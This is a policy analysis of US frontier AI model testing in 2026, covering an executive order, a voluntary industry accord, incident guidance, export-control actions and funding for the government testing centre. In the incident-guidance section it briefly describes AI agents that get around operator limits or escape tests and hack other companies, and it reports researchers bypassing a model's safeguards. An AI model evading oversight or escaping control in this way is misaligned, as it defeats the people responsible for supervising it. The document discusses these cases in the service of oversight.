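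In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre evaluate their models before release. The department had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A spokesperson called those two agreements memoranda of understanding, which usually record what each side intends to do and aren't binding in the way a contract is. A developer that held back a model would probably not be breaking the law, even though it would be breaking a promise.

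### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In the text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he based his authority on the Constitution and federal law in general, whereas Biden had relied on the DPA. Trump did not need a statute to invite companies to cooperate, because an invitation imposes no duty. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with four steps:

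1. The agencies develop a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development reaches that level. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others.
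3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The agencies have to protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Government testers could start on 30 January, 30 days before the banks get the model and 61 days before the public does.

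Because coverage depends on what a model can do, the order could apply to a powerful model that took relatively little computation to train. But a developer cannot be sure in advance whether its model will be covered, and may not be allowed to see the whole test. The order also concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons.

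Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order gives the government no power to delay a release, even if the testers find something alarming.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). But the Congressional Research Service warned that the process could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also pointed out that the government would be storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in systems that attackers might target. Companies that took part could face closer questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. In 2024, BIS tried to use the DPA to require answers on some of the same subjects, so officials might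 now get that information by agreement.

### The unpublished framework

CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Three people told Axios that the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). They also said that the government hosts the models in secure environments during the review, and that the framework limits the use of a new model by the developer's own employees for the 30 days.

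If that last detail is right, the framework goes further than the order, which mentions government access but no limit on the company's own use. The limit could hamper a developer that uses its newest model to write code or do research. The exemption for open-source models is also questionable on security grounds, because developers cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The order provides for access only to covered frontier models, though the NSA presumably has to test other models to find out which are covered.

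Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute relies on developers' consent to test American models.

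### The September accord and the October guidance

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI but is not among the six. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring is effective, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

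The accord is voluntary, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditors and internal teams report to the company's board committee, and none of the four promises includes a report to the government. The companies also promised to meet to agree on safety standards. Officials do not appear to have arranged those meetings under section 708 of the DPA, so the companies probably cannot rely on its antitrust defence.

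The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, by which time they also aim to have held the first meetings of their board committees. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. A company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might also have to answer to the FTC for deceiving its customers.

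Trump had meanwhile put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force told AI companies to report incidents when it started work in October, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preparing for and handling incidents (National Law Review, 2026).

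The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's limits or oversight. They defined a near miss as a control incident that was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen. They ask companies to report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA after making any reports the law requires. Unlike California's law, the definition of a control incident clearly covers an agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone.

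The definition excludes an agent that follows hidden instructions from an attacker, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. This keeps the category clear, but a developer may need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved. The agencies also ask companies to keep the model's weights, logs and records of its reasoning to the extent an investigation requires. A court, a congressional committee or BIS could later demand the records that companies keep.

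Developers have given the government some important information without an order. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that American developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies did not name the affected systems. The companies had good reasons to cooperate, since a serious weakness in cryptography would endanger them too, but they have less reason to volunteer a result that might delay a profitable product.

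### The charge that this is licensing in practice

Several critics think developers now need the government's permission to release a model, despite section 3(c). Their best evidence is what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

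BIS acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nineteen days. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic therefore accepted continuing duties that no statute imposed.

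OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also delayed. On 29 June, Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that it was waiting for government approval. He took this as a sign that officials were not singling out Anthropic. The model then had a two-week limited release, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She saw no legal basis for the process, which she thought rested on government pressure and probably on the companies' judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

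The order supports the administration's answer. A developer can decline to take part without violating the order, which sets no penalty. The Fable 5 restrictions came from export control law and applied to a model already on sale, so they were not a refusal of permission under the order. Both episodes also took place before the agencies had finished the framework.

But section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 of the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaching section 3(c). It could challenge the use of export controls, but Congress has exempted most BIS decisions under export control law from the usual court review of agency action.

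The legal basis for the Fable 5 order also looks doubtful. People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and BIS had long advised that remote use of computing was a service outside its export rules. The Atlantic Council argues that export controls are meant for defined uses, such as developing a weapon, and fit poorly when used to withdraw a running service from a whole class of users. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July to let federal authorities halt models, which they might not have thought necessary if officials clearly had that power. Anthropic and the department settled privately, so no court ruled on the order's legality.

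"Licensing" is therefore a fair description of the pressure on the largest closed developers in June 2026, though not of the order itself. A company that declines a review risks an export order under criteria it has never seen. A licensing law would be stricter in one way, because every covered developer would have to apply, but it would normally give applicants published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

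Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that Trump's order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking. BIS, by contrast, published its 2024 proposal and took comments on it. De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle, and suggests that officials could publish the capabilities that trigger a review while keeping the test questions secret. Export rules for encryption already have published thresholds, such as key length, while the government's assessment methods stay classified.

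### CAISSI's legal basis and budget

No act of Congress appears to establish CAISSI by name. The Commerce Department created it inside NIST, and it relies on NIST's general powers. Under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, these include research on how to measure AI systems and work on voluntary standards. These powers let CAISSI's staff study a model that a developer offers, but not demand one. Because the department created the centre itself, a Commerce Secretary can change its name and priorities, and could probably close it unless Congress had funded it with instructions to keep it open.

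CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That puts the British institute's budget at roughly $80 million, although most leading developers are American. The Defense Department's July 2025 contracts with AI developers were each worth up to $200 million, or 20 years of CAISI's budget. If CAISI spent half its budget on specialists who cost $300,000 a year each, including overheads, it could employ about 17 of them.

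Testing is also taking more work. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They now have to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right result. An agent that works for hours leaves a very long record for them to check.

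CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House made a former Anthropic researcher resign within days of taking the job. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June report based on unnamed sources, says that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop while agencies carried out the new order. They also had it take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials were angry because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt, which the Associated Press found was still in place in November.

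Secrecy makes sense for a test that shows how to attack a power grid, since the report could help an attacker. It is harder to justify for a general comparison of how well models resist misuse. The centre used to publish such comparisons, and outside researchers could check them. Without published results, Congress has little evidence of what it is getting for the $10 million.

### Whether Title III could pay for tests

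Title III of the DPA covers services, processes and equipment that the defense industrial base needs. Officials do not appear to have used it to fund model testing, but they might try to use it to buy at least three things.

A secure test laboratory would need guarded rooms and computers cut off from outside networks, so that a model could not escape and nobody could steal its weights. Officials would struggle to buy the building under section 303, but they could equip an existing laboratory, private or government-owned, if they could show it was an industrial facility. That would be easier to show for a defense contractor's test site than for a room at NIST.

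A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks with a way to score the answers, consists mostly of expert work and would probably count as a service or a process. It would be cheap by the standards of Title III, far below the $50 million limit. But the government would have difficulty making the required finding that industry cannot be expected to provide it in time, because companies and universities constantly publish new benchmarks. The finding would be easier to make for a test based on secret information about weapons, because only people with security clearances could write it.

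The best use of Title III would be for the government to commit to buying a set number of evaluations a year from an independent evaluator, for up to ten years. The evaluator could then hire specialists and buy equipment without depending on developers for income. Officials could justify tests of a model's reliability for military use fairly easily, but tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would raise the same doubt as under section 705, because they concern danger more than supply.

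Even then, the money would pay for the testers' time but would not give them a model to test. The President would also have to find that Title III was the most cost-effective and practical way to meet the need, unless he waived that condition. For a programme costing a few million dollars, a larger appropriation for CAISI would be simpler and wouldn't depend on repeated extensions of the DPA.

### Appropriations, research agreements and defence contracts

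| Source of support | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appropriations | Permanent staff, equipment and public research | Congress may change the amount every year |
| Research agreements | Joint work with a developer that provides its model | The government cannot pay the developer |
| Defence contracts | Tests of models the military wants to use | Civilian risks may come second |
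| DPA Title III | A long commitment to an outside evaluator | Findings, a link to defense and a sunset |

Ordinary appropriations are the most straightforward way to pay for testing. Congress can give NIST money for CAISI without a finding about national defense, and can attach conditions, such as a duty to publish results. But stopgap funding laws usually keep an agency near the previous year's level and bar it from starting new programmes. Executive Order 14409 provides no money and depends on what Congress has already appropriated. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had made no specific request for fiscal 2027 to pay for the order's new clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities. The order also requires the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support developing advanced AI tools for finding software flaws. Such grants would help defenders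 but would not pay for evaluations of frontier models.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory and a company can share staff, equipment and results. The law protects the company's trade secrets and lets the laboratory keep some joint results confidential for up to five years. The laboratory cannot give the company money, but the company can pay the laboratory. A developer could therefore help pay for the government's tests of its own model. This would ease CAISI's budget problem but could make its staff reluctant to upset a company that helped pay their salaries. Congress lets the Food and Drug Administration charge drug makers fees for reviewing their products. Congress could require similar fees for model tests, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its contribution.

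The Defense Department has the most money, and it can refuse to use a model until the supplier lets it run tests. It can also hire outside evaluators. But its contracts cover only models it wants to buy, and it will care most about whether they work for soldiers. When it excluded Anthropic's products from its systems, it lost its leverage as a customer of the company.

### Proposals for more money and independence

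OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The company may be sincere about safety, but it also has a commercial reason to favour a civilian centre it already works with. Analysts cited in the June Hindustan Times report said developers might worry that national security officials would find a model risky and slow its release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a different use of defence money. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors, though government agencies would still make the final decision. The NSA's director now helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can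 catch a mistake. The research centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, which would keep the added cost down, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The plan would deal with the developers' influence better than the accord does, because under the accord each company chooses its own auditor. It would do less about the government's influence. The research centres get most of their money from the Defense Department, which buys AI models and may want a particular one approved quickly. An assessor could still document a disagreement with the NSA, and Congress could ask to see the record.

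The more immediate worry is White House influence. Officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the news agency that closer ties to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could gain influence inside the government and still lose the freedom to publish findings that embarrass it.

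A statute could protect CAISI better than a larger budget alone. In 2024 committees in the House and Senate approved separate bills to establish the centre in law, but Congress enacted neither. A new bill could give the director a fixed term, authorise funding for several years and require the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation, with a classified annex for details that could help an attacker. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A President could try to remove the director, but would have to do so openly, and the centre would break the law if it stopped publishing.
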